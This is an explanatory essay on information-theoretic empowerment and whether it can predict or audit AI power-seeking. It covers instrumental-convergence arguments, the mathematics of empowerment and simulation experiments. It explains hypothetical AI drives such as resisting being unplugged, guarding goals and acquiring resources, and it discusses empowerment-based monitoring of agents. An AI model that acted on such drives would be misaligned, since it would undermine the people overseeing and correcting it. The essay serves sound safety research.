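# Empowerment and Power-Seeking: Can a Measure of an Agent's Control Predict or Audit Its Pursuit of Power?

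## Power-seeking, empowerment and the question that links them

Empowerment is a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can influence what its sensors later register. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed it in 2005 as a general guide for animals and robots without a particular task. The term power-seeking comes from a different literature, on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and means behaviour that leaves an agent better able to reach its goals, whatever they are. Some researchers expect capable AI systems to behave like this by default, possibly at the expense of the people around them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that recognising an AI that is amassing power requires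 a way to measure power. Empowerment is one candidate, but it describes how much control a situation offers, while the worry is about what an agent will do.

### A robot behind locked doors

Both literatures describe the world in the same few terms, introduced here with the example of a delivery robot. The robot works on one floor of an office building, where a corridor connects a mail room, a charging bay and five offices. Opening an office door requires a keycard, and a spare one hangs in the mail room.

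The robot is the agent. Its possible actions at each step are to drive through a door, pick something up, put it down or wait. The state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot, the parcel and the keycard are and how much charge the battery holds. The robot's sensor may give it only part of this information. If the sensor reads only the room number, two states that differ only in the parcel's location look the same to the robot.

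A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Drive to the charging bay whenever the battery is low" could be part of a policy. A reward is a number attached to a state to represent the goal, such as one point for every minute the parcel spends in office 3. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probability that each action leads from one state to another, make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters, such as whether the robot has already taken the keycard.

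The reward in a Markov decision process (MDP) can be changed without changing the environment. The same robot in the same building has a different goal if it is given a different reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts with an MDP that has no reward and then examines what the best policies look like as the reward varies. People had already been asking this question in prose, and the paper puts it in mathematical form.

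### Why different goals could call for the same means

Suppose an observer knows the floor plan but not the reward. If the robot's goal is in any of the five offices, it needs a keycard, so the observer can predict a trip to the mail room without knowing which office it is. The prediction fails if the robot earns its reward by sitting in the charging bay. Instrumental convergence is the same kind of guess on a much larger scale. Some things are useful for so many goals that we can expect agents to pursue them even when we don't know what the agents' goals are.

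Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, he considered a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to rewrite itself, because better algorithms would improve every later game. It also has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is and to guard it, because a rewrite that changed the goal would ruin every later game by its present standard. It has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, including chess. It also has a reason to avoid being unplugged, because it could not play chess while unplugged.

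This chain of reasoning doesn't depend on how engineers built the machine. Omohundro assumed only that it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the self-protection step to a single conditional about chess and being turned off. The conditional is easy to understand, but how far it applies to a given machine depends on whether the machine foresees being unplugged and on what its makers have done to counteract its tendency to protect itself.

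The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". A final goal is one the agent values for its own sake. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue convergent values. The thesis therefore combines a claim about the environment, such as that the keycard opens five doors, with a prediction about the agent, such as that a robot will fetch the card. The prediction also assumes that the robot recognises what the card is good for and that fetching it is worth the trouble. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise what is useful, so he wrote mainly about hypothetical agents far more capable than people.

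He named five convergent values:

- Self-preservation: an agent that is still around can usually do something for its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals: an agent that still has its present goals tomorrow is more likely to act on them tomorrow.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and more information tend to produce better decisions.
- Technological perfection: efficient tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
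- Resource acquisition: matter, energy, space and time can serve nearly any project.

Bostrom also described exceptions to each value. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust its promises. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. Collecting resources takes effort, and an agent without an easy way to do it may leave them alone. When it takes almost no effort, however, even a modest goal doesn't limit how much an agent accumulates. An agent that set out to make 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to recheck that it had made 32.

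He was wary of the word "drive" as well. Most people file a tax return because they calculate that it is useful, and they would stop if the calculation came out differently, so nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also did not think that knowing the convergent values made an agent's particular actions easy to predict, because a very capable agent might pursue them in ways nobody had thought of.

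Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that the concept of power has little explicit role in Omohundro's or Bostrom's papers and that later researchers brought it in. The concept naturally covers survival, resources, information and better cognition, since each makes an agent more able to get things done. Turner and colleagues accordingly define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away. On their definition, one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states where the agent has more power. Researchers dispute whether most goals favour such actions. Tarsney finds at least an element of truth in the claim that they do, but doubts that it always predicts much about an agent whose final goals are unknown, because the agent's options often cannot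 be ranked by power.

### A measure of control without a task

The Hertfordshire group started from biology and robotics. Designers of adaptive systems usually write a new utility function (a rule that scores situations as better or worse) for each machine and each job. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a single function that would suit any creature. They observed that several quantities worth having give an agent more options. More sugar around a bacterium lets it survive longer and reach more places, higher status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money in the bank lets a person do more. In the board game Othello, a player with more available moves is on average better off.

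Counting an agent's available actions does not measure its control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv explain in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that an agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control, whereas an agent that can reliably bring about two results it can tell apart has two futures to choose from. The measure therefore has to count outcomes, which requires a way to decide which outcomes differ. Turning a page with the left hand feels different from turning it with the right, for example, but leaves the same page open. Their solution was to treat outcomes as different only if the agent's own sensors can distinguish them. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, that ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the neuron fire.

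Empowerment is formally defined as a channel capacity, a quantity from communication theory, with the agent's actions as the message sent and its later sensor readings as the message received. When each action has only one possible outcome, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent can bring about. Suppose the delivery robot senses only which room it is in. Standing in the corridor with a keycard, it can be in any of eight places one step later, which gives 3 bits. Without the card it can be in only three, which gives about 1.6 bits. The calculation doesn't require specifying the robot's purpose. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, compare empowerment to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even with no bottle to open.

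Klyubin and colleagues described maximising empowerment as keeping one's options open, other things being equal. They also offered a rule of thumb for anyone unsure what to do, which was to choose actions that lead to higher status, more power, more money and more control. They meant this as sound advice, and it resembles the list Omohundro wrote two years later, but the reasoning is different. They proposed empowerment as a motive in its own right, to build into a machine or look for in evolved creatures. Instrumental convergence requires no such motive, because an agent that wants to win at chess or make paperclips seeks control as a means to that goal.

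### Having control, using it and seeking more

Three hypothetical robots work on identical floors. The building manager has clipped a keycard to the first, which drives to office 3 every morning and nowhere else. The second has no card and goes to either the mail room or the charging bay with equal probability. The third also has no card, and it spends each morning in the mail room trying to work the spare card loose from its hook.

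Measured from the corridor, one step ahead, the first robot has 3 bits of empowerment and the other two have about 1.6 each. The first robot ranks highest even though someone else equipped it and it shows no interest in getting more. A longer horizon (more steps between the actions and the sensor reading) would not separate the second robot from the third, because empowerment depends on what an agent could do, and both could take the card if they tried.

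Effective empowerment is a separate quantity that measures how much control a robot exercises. It is the number of bits that the robot's actions carry about later states under the policy it actually follows. The second robot exercises 1 bit, the equivalent of a coin toss. The first exercises none because it always does the same thing, though it still delivers the parcels to office 3. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, similarly distinguish potential from actual empowerment, using an example they credit to Polani. A footballer with the ball has high potential empowerment over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, the wish to score leaves only one option, so actual empowerment falls.

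Wilson and colleagues' simulation is a good test of the distinction. An agent in a small maze can go left, go right or visit a cue. Cheese lies on one side and an electric shock on the other, and the cue shows which is which. Once the agent goes left or right, it cannot leave. At the start it has 1 bit of potential empowerment, because left and right look equally uncertain and so count as one option. After visiting the cue it has about 1.58 bits, the most that three actions allow. At the cheese it has 0. An agent that likes cheese always takes the same route, so by their measure its actual empowerment is 0 throughout. Its first move still increases the control available to it, so someone who saw only that move might call it power-seeking, but its second move removes all of that control.

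Seeking concerns the choice between actions, and a single choice is weak evidence of a tendency. The delivery robot might take the keycard because its designers told it to maximise its options, because today's parcel is for office 3, or because the card was stuck to the parcel. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, the action seeks power in all three cases, as long as the card leaves the robot better able to achieve a range of goals. To tell the cases apart, one would have to change the circumstances, for instance by giving the robot a parcel for the charging bay and seeing whether it still takes the card.

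### Three questions

Whether empowerment can predict or audit the pursuit of power is really three questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Agents built to maximise empowerment seek more control, but only control that their sensors register. A robot that senses only room numbers, for example, gains nothing directly by taking over the building's heating. Whether such agents behave like power-seekers, by hoarding resources, avoiding destruction or getting in people's way, depends on the environment and on what they can perceive. Researchers can test this by building them.

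A situation's empowerment does not always predict where agents with other goals will go. The cheese-liking agent, for example, ends up in the least empowered place in its maze. Conversely, Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an empowerment maximiser will not seek out a goal state that offers little empowerment. In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with two other measures: how reliably a person could attain a set of possible goals, and how much the person's behaviour reveals about the goal. The scores were correlated, but the same state scored best on them only about half the time.

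Researchers have begun to measure empowerment in real systems, but do these measurements reveal a tendency to seek power? *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) presents an estimator for AI agents that work through text. It reports a strong correlation between empowerment and success at tasks in games, web browsing and tool use, and suggests using the estimator to monitor behaviour. The correlation is encouraging for measuring competence, but it complicates auditing for power-seeking, because a robot that is merely good at delivering parcels would also score well.

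## How empowerment is defined and calculated

Counting rooms gives the delivery robot's empowerment only if each action has one certain result. Wheels can slip and doors can jam, so the general definition must use probabilities. It relies on entropy, mutual information and channel capacity, three quantities from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

### From entropy to channel capacity

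Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A robot that is equally likely to be in any of eight places has log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a robot whose location is certain has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X.

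Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The two expressions always give the same number. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between the rooms on its left and right, and one time in ten it ends up in the wrong one. Its sensor reading has 1 bit of entropy. Someone who knows the choice still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the reading, so the choice and the reading share 0.53 bits of information.

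A channel is a fixed table of probabilities p(y|x), which gives the chance of each output for each input. The mutual information between input and output depends on the channel and also on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes the second dependence by taking the best case:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

In communication engineering, this is the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably. For empowerment, the environment is the channel, with actions going in and sensor readings coming out. Write Aⁿ for a sequence of n actions, and Oₙ for the sensor reading after the last of them. The n-step empowerment of a state s is

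Eₙ(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Oₙ | s)

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on the possible action sequences. In this original form, the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and does not read its sensor until the end, which engineers call open-loop control. Salge and colleagues note that each sequence can then be treated as a single action with no internal structure, which makes the calculation much simpler.

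They also stress that the channel has to describe what happens when someone sets the action, regardless of what the agent normally does. Suppose a robot parks in the mail room whenever it rains. Its log would show a correlation between parking there and a wet floor at the front door, but the rain caused both. Ordinary records of behaviour can therefore give the wrong channel unless the analyst can rule out a common cause like this.

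### Counting cells on a grid

In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one sensor reading. Knowing the sequence removes all uncertainty about the reading, so H(Oₙ|Aⁿ) is zero and the mutual information equals H(Oₙ). This entropy is largest when all reachable readings are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of readings the agent can reach, as with the delivery robot's rooms.

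In one example, an agent on a square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. It senses only its own position. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays in place.

| Position | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

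Five actions make 25 two-step sequences, but on open floor these end in only 13 different cells. Going north and then south, for example, has the same result as staying put twice. Klyubin and colleagues made the same count for five-step sequences in a ten-by-ten-cell maze. Empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent could reach 11 cells from the most cramped position and 46 from the best one.

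The two expressions for mutual information each give an upper bound on empowerment. The first is I(Aⁿ; Oₙ) = H(Aⁿ) − H(Aⁿ|Oₙ). Conditional entropy is never negative, so the mutual information cannot exceed H(Aⁿ). With k actions there are kⁿ sequences, so empowerment is at most n log₂ k. The second is I(Aⁿ; Oₙ) = H(Oₙ) − H(Oₙ|Aⁿ), so the mutual information also cannot exceed H(Oₙ), and a sensor with m possible readings limits empowerment to log₂ m. In the maze, the action bound for two steps is 2 log₂ 5 = 4.64 bits. The sensor bound is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, which is the lower of the two from three steps onwards.

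In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) uses the same pair of expressions to explain that a high score requires varied outcomes and actions that control them. A die has six outcomes, but an agent that can only throw it has no empowerment over the number that comes up.

### Why the definition takes a maximum

Giving every action the same probability is simpler than maximising, but it can greatly underestimate empowerment. The error is small on the open floor, where the mutual information is 3.54 bits if all 25 two-step sequences are equally likely, compared with a maximum of 3.70. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give an example with a much larger error. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same state and one leads to a different state, so it can choose between two outcomes. Under equal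 probabilities, the odd action comes up only once in a hundred times, and the mutual information is just over 0.05 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The capacity is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, because the maximisation gives half of the probability to the odd action and divides the other half among the 99 duplicates.

If all actions are given equal probability, the score depends on how many redundant actions the designer listed. Adding a hundred buttons that do the same thing as an existing one changes the mutual information but not the capacity.

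### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When outcomes are uncertain, counting no longer works, and calculating empowerment requires a search for the best probabilities of the action sequences. The standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It requires the channel, which is the probability p(o|a) of each sensor reading o after each action sequence a, and works as follows.

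1. Give every action sequence the same probability. None may start at zero, because the later steps cannot bring it back.
2. Use these probabilities to work out how likely each sensor reading is overall. Call this p(o).
3. For each sequence, measure how far its own results depart from that overall picture: d(a) = Σ p(o|a) log₂ [p(o|a) / p(o)].
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to one.
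5. Average d(a) over the sequences, weighted by their probabilities, to get the current estimate of empowerment. Return to step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

This shifts probability towards actions with distinctive results. With the 100 actions, the shared outcome starts with a probability of 0.99 and the rare one with 0.01. For the odd action, d is log₂ 100, so step 4 multiplies its probability by 100, from 0.01 to 1. The probability of each of the 99 duplicates rises by only about 1%, which brings their total to 1 as well. After rescaling, the odd action has half the probability and the duplicates share the other half, and the algorithm has found the answer in one pass. One pass is also enough in any other deterministic world, because step 4 then divides each action's probability by that of its outcome.

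The search takes more passes when outcomes are noisy. Suppose the robot stands at a sticky door and can either push, which opens the door half the time, or wait, which never opens it. Equal probabilities give 0.311 bits. The first pass lowers the probability of pushing to 46%, which gives 0.317 bits, and the next lowers it to 44%. The probability settles at 40%, where the capacity is 0.322 bits. There, d is the same for both actions, so shifting probability between them no longer gains anything. Pushing gets less probability than waiting because its result is less reliable.

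Longer horizons require much more computation because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent with five actions to choose from at each step has 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten. For continuous sensor readings, Jung and colleagues replaced the sum in step 3 with an average over random samples, and the computation in each pass then grew with the square of the number of sequences.

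### The maximising probabilities do not describe behaviour

The algorithm produces a set of action probabilities along with the capacity. These probabilities serve only to score the state and do not predict what the agent will do. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, call the sequences in the calculation "probing" actions and emphasise that the agent never carries them out.

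Even an agent that maximises empowerment does not choose its actions according to the probabilities used to calculate it. In the corner of the grid, with a two-step horizon, those probabilities give the agent a one-in-six chance of ending in each of the six reachable cells, including the corner itself. But the agent compares the empowerment of the neighbouring cells and always leaves the corner, because a cell one step along the wall scores 3 bits and the corner scores 2.58. An agent with some other goal has no reason to follow the probabilities or to move towards higher empowerment.

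### How the horizon, the sensor and noise change the result

Anyone who calculates empowerment has to choose a horizon and a sensor, and different choices can rank the same states differently.

With a one-step horizon, only adjacent walls affect an agent's empowerment. An agent in a small closed room can score the same as one in an open field if the walls are more than a step away. With a longer horizon, more distant features also count. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. A waiting passenger raised the empowerment of the pick-up point and of cells up to two steps away, because the taxi could reach the passenger from those cells with at least one step left for the pick-up.

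Changing the horizon can also reverse the ranking of two states. Jung and colleagues worked through a world with three states and two actions, and expressed the results as an effective number of outcomes, which is 2 raised to the empowerment in bits. State 3 is a trap that no action can leave, so it scores 1 outcome, or 0 bits, at every horizon. State 2 always scores 2. State 1 scores 1.71 at one step, 2.17 at two and 2.02 at five, so it ranks below state 2 for an agent that looks one step ahead but above it for one that looks two steps ahead. The example also gives another reason for maximising. With equal probabilities, the score of state 2 drops to 1.14 by the fifth step because so many of the 32 sequences end in the trap.

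If the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell of the maze from every other, all cells score log₂ 100 and the measure no longer distinguishes between them. An overly detailed sensor has a similar effect. If it records every action the agent has taken, each action sequence produces a different reading and every state scores n log₂ k. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since agents that know and can do everything find no state better than another.

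Klyubin and colleagues tested how the choice of sensor affects empowerment by putting a box in the middle of an open grid. When the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment was highest near the box, because different routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not see it, the box did not change empowerment. An immovable box lowered empowerment around it by blocking the way, whether or not the agent could see it.

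Calculated empowerment also depends on how much is known about the current state. Suppose a switch turns a lamp on when up under one kind of wiring and when down under another. Someone who knows the wiring calculates 1 bit of empowerment, but an agent that considers both kinds equally likely calculates 0, because either setting gives an even chance of light. Salge and colleagues report more generally that, averaged over states, empowerment calculated with full knowledge of the state is never lower than empowerment calculated with less. An outside analyst who knows more about the state than the agent does may therefore find more control than the agent could find for itself.

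Noise normally lowers empowerment because it makes the results of different actions overlap, but in a continuous world the definition needs some noise to work. If a robot's position could be measured with unlimited precision, any two actions would leave it in at least slightly different places, and every state would score the maximum. Jung and colleagues added a little noise to their simulations for this reason. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, ask researchers to report their resolution or noise model and keep it fixed when comparing systems. Otherwise, a robot could appear to gain control only because its position was measured more precisely.

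### Estimates for large problems

A camera image has far too many possible values for the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to list, and the probabilities that make up the channel are usually unknown. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, approached the problem from the other side of the mutual information, H(A) − H(A|O). The first term is easy, because the researcher chooses the action probabilities. The second is the uncertainty about which actions the agent took, for someone who sees where it started and where it ended up. They trained a neural network, called a decoder, to make that guess. If q(a|o, s) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the actions actually taken, then

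I(A; O | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(a|o, s)

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound. It is called "variational" because it replaces a distribution that nobody can calculate with an adjustable one, here the decoder's. The two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities are right, and any error lowers the bound. If an agent goes left or right with equal probability and always ends up on the side it chose, the true mutual information is 1 bit. A half-trained decoder that gives the correct direction a probability of only 90% produces a bound of 0.85 bits.

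The method alternates between training the decoder on recorded experience and adjusting the action probabilities to raise the bound, so it doesn't need the channel's probabilities. In environments small enough for an exact calculation, Mohamed and Rezende found that agents guided by the estimate behaved like agents guided by the exact value. To save time, they also trained a network to output a state's empowerment directly. This network's errors can go in either direction, so its output is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

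*Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) estimates empowerment for continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a motor. It assumes that outcomes follow normal distributions whose mean and variance come from a neural network, which allows formulas to replace most of the sampling. On a simulated pendulum with known dynamics, the estimate was highest when the pendulum stood upright and still. Other estimators learn by distinguishing the real outcomes of actions from mismatched ones, and *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* adapts that approach to text.

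A lower-bound estimate of empowerment can be low because the agent has little control or because the decoder is poor. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend calculating empowerment exactly for small discrete systems. For larger ones, they recommend publishing a lower bound together with the estimator's settings and its uncertainty.

### Agents that react along the way

Open-loop empowerment assumes that the agent chooses a sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing the results along the way. Most agents observe as they act, and in a noisy world adjusting to what they observe gives them more control than any fixed sequence. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected this difference to be small in most scenarios.

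Tiomkin and colleagues built a simulation in which open-loop empowerment differs greatly from empowerment calculated for a robot that can correct its course. The robot starts in a narrow corridor, which a three-cell bridge with water on both sides connects to an open area. At each step, wind may push the robot into a random neighbouring cell, and a robot that falls into the water can no longer act. Open-loop empowerment falls as the robot starts to cross and recovers only after the middle of the bridge, because many action sequences fixed in advance end in the water. A robot that always moved towards higher open-loop empowerment would therefore stay in the corridor. If the robot can correct its course after each gust, its empowerment rises steadily all the way across. The two versions are equal when there is no wind, and the gap between them widens as the wind gets stronger.

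Allowing for reactions complicates the mathematics, because information now flows from states to actions as well as from actions to states. Philippe Capdepuy proposed a solution based on directed information, a quantity that James Massey had introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats Capdepuy's version as the more general definition of empowerment. For n steps, with Aₜ as the action that leads to state Sₜ, directed information is

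I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁…Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀…Sₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the steps t from 1 to n. Each term asks how much the actions so far reveal about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already revealed. Later actions play no part in it, so the agent gets no credit for merely responding to events.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define empowerment as the largest directed information that any policy can achieve, including policies that depend on the whole history. The ceiling of n log₂ k still applies. Their version measures influence over the whole trajectory rather than only the endpoint, so it is never lower than the open-loop value. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. On the open grid floor, all 25 two-step sequences trace different paths, so empowerment is 4.64 bits, compared with 3.70 in the endpoint version. In the corner there are 11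 paths, so it is 3.46 bits, compared with 2.58. A value in bits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

Tiomkin and colleagues' own measure, process empowerment, is the largest mutual information between the final state and all the actions and intermediate states before it. They chose this form because an extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can calculate it, and they acknowledge that it includes the influence of noise as well as the agent's. For example, suppose a gust blows a helpless robot left or right with equal probability, and the robot stays where it lands. Its position after the gust fully predicts its final position, so process empowerment is 1 bit even though the robot controlled nothing. A version that counts only the effect of the actions would avoid this, but Tiomkin and colleagues had no comparably convenient algorithm for it.

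### Effective empowerment and the entropy of the policy

Effective empowerment, the measure of how much control an agent exercises, takes no maximum. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced it for a practical reason: researchers can record an agent's behaviour, but they rarely have recordings of the best possible behaviour. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* defines it as

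E(π) = average over visited states s of I(A; S′ | s)

Here π is the policy, A is the agent's present action and S′ is a state at a randomly chosen later time. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead that time tends to be, with an average of nine steps when γ = 0.9. The 2024 paper sums the terms over time instead of averaging them, giving later terms less weight. If all the terms are equal before discounting and γ = 0.9, the sum is ten times the average.

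For the same horizon and the same outcome variable, effective empowerment cannot exceed empowerment, because the agent's actual policy is one of the candidates over which the maximum runs. A tighter limit follows from the definition of mutual information. In any state s,

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s) ≤ H(A | s)

since the entropy of a choice among discrete actions is never negative. The right-hand side is the entropy of the policy in that state. Averaged over the states the agent visits, effective empowerment is therefore at most the average entropy of the policy. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so its entropy is zero, and so is its effective empowerment, however much control the agent has. The result carries over to directed information, because under a deterministic policy the earlier states already reveal every action.

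If the delivery robot with a keycard chooses uniformly at random among its eight options in the corridor, its effective empowerment equals its empowerment, 3 bits. If it goes to office 3 with 90% probability and divides the rest equally among the other seven options, its effective empowerment is 0.75 bits. At 99% it is 0.11 bits, and at 100% it is zero. The robot has the same control over where it ends up in all four cases, but its effective empowerment is highest when it chooses at random. Likewise, a robot that always takes the spare keycard in the morning has zero effective empowerment for that choice, although the card raises its empowerment.

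The limit also makes the score depend on how the analyst describes the state. Suppose parcels for the five offices arrive equally often, and the robot delivers each one correctly. If the state includes the address on the parcel, the address determines the robot's action, and effective empowerment in the corridor is zero. If the analyst leaves the address out, the robot's choices look random, and effective empowerment for the same deliveries is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

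## What empowerment-maximising agents did in experiments

Empowerment assigns a number to a situation, so an experiment also needs a rule that turns numbers into actions. Most researchers have used a greedy rule, which the agent applies at every step:

1. For each action available now, predict the state it would lead to.
2. Calculate the n-step empowerment of each of those states.
3. Take the action that leads to the highest value, then start again from the new state.

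The agent compares only states one step away, although each state's empowerment depends on what the agent could do over the n steps after that. Because it does not plan a route to the most empowered state, it stays put if all neighbouring states score lower than its current one, even if a much better state lies a few steps further on.

Whether the rule makes an agent acquire something can depend on the horizon. Suppose the delivery robot is in the mail room without a keycard, and its sensor registers only which room it is in. With a two-step horizon, taking the card leads to a state with 3 bits of empowerment, because all eight places are then within two steps. Waiting, or driving out without the card, leads to a state with only 1.58 bits, so the robot takes the card. With a three-step horizon, waiting also leads to a state with 3 bits, because the robot could still take the card and reach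 any office in time. The robot still won't leave without the card, but taking it no longer scores higher than waiting beside it.

If the agent calculates empowerment exactly and no two actions tie, the greedy rule is a deterministic policy. An agent that seeks only empowerment can therefore have an effective empowerment of zero.

Researchers can instead use empowerment as a reward that the agent learns to accumulate over time. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, distinguish two ways of using empowerment. In one, the agent learns to visit states with high empowerment. In the other, it chooses actions with the probabilities that maximise the mutual information, which are normally used only to calculate a state's empowerment. These actions have clearly distinguishable results, but they don't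 necessarily lead to states with high empowerment.

### Mazes and balancing tasks

Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment in a maze and in a box-pushing world on an open grid. The maps indicate where a greedy agent would go. In the maze, it would leave cramped positions for better-connected ones nearby. On the grid, it would approach a box only if it could both see and push it, and it might then move the box. Such an agent keeps its options open, but neither world contained resources to stockpile or other agents to obstruct.

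Jung and colleagues applied the greedy rule to physical control problems. In one, a pendulum hung from a motor too weak to lift it in a single movement, so it had to swing back and forth to gather energy. The agent sensed the pendulum's angle and speed and had an exact model of how it responded to the motor. Its horizon was three steps, which gave 125 possible action sequences. In a 20-second run, the agent swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced. It behaved almost identically to a controller that Jung and colleagues calculated to reach the upright position as quickly as possible, although the empowerment agent had not been given that goal.

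The agent has most control when the pendulum is upright, because the pendulum is unstable there and a small push to either side soon makes a large difference to its motion. By keeping it upright, the agent kept many different future states within reach. The experiment could not have shown the agent changing its surroundings, storing anything or affecting another agent, because the setup made none of these possible.

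The agent had no reward for balancing, but the experimenters also influenced the result by choosing its settings knowing what behaviour they hoped to see. Jung and colleagues report that they looked for the shortest horizon "necessary to achieve the desired effect" in each task, and that they knew no better way than trial and error to set the horizon, the timing and the added noise.

Jung and colleagues also set up two harder tasks: a bicycle that falls over unless the rider steers and leans, and a two-link gymnast on a high bar. For the gymnast, they added a balancing action taken from a conventional controller. They describe all three tasks as problems of keeping a system "alive", and consider empowerment particularly well suited to such problems. Once the bicycle has fallen, for example, no action has any effect and its empowerment is zero. Staying upright and keeping options open require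 much the same behaviour in these tasks, so success in them is a weak guide to how empowerment-maximising agents would behave elsewhere.

### An agent that rebuilds its surroundings

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) provides the clearest evidence that empowerment can lead an agent to change its world. The experiments use a three-dimensional world of blocks, loosely based on Minecraft. On each turn, the agent can move in one of four directions, take or place a block in any of six adjacent positions, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. It can carry one block at a time.

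The agent looks 15 steps ahead. Its 12 actions make about 15 quadrillion sequences of that length, so it tries 1,000 at random and counts the different positions it would end up in. It predicts the results with an exact model of the whole world, including every block, but nothing except its own position affects the count. Because the sampling is random, the agent's choices vary when several actions score about the same.

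In the first experiment, Salge and colleagues put the same controller into three different bodies. Each agent spent 1,000 turns in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the lower five layers.

- The standard agent could climb one block at a time. It usually dug down first and then used the blocks to build something like a staircase, which let it reach the upper levels.
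- An agent that could not climb mostly stayed on the surface, because it could never have got out of a hole. Its estimate still counted the places it could reach by digging, so it scored well for options it never used and could not have reversed.
- A flying agent treated the earth as an obstacle. It took blocks out of the middle of the world and destroyed them.

Salge and colleagues also calculated how much empowerment each world would offer an agent with a different body. The climber's finished world offered the climber more empowerment than it offered the other two agents, and the flyer's world also offered the most to the flyer. But a second climber could have used the first one's staircase straight away.

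The observed behaviour shows an agent that keeps its options open by altering its surroundings. The experiment could not have shown hoarding, because the agent could hold only one block and its sensor did not register what it held. A block mattered only if it changed where the agent could go. The flying agent discarded material that a hoarder would have kept.

The second experiment added lava, which kills any agent next to it. A dead agent cannot move, so its empowerment is zero. A stream of lava divided the world in two, and the agent started on the smaller side. It usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. Salge and colleagues interpret each step as following a local rise in empowerment, rather than a goal of reaching the other side. In their account, carrying the block gave the agent more options, and so did placing it.

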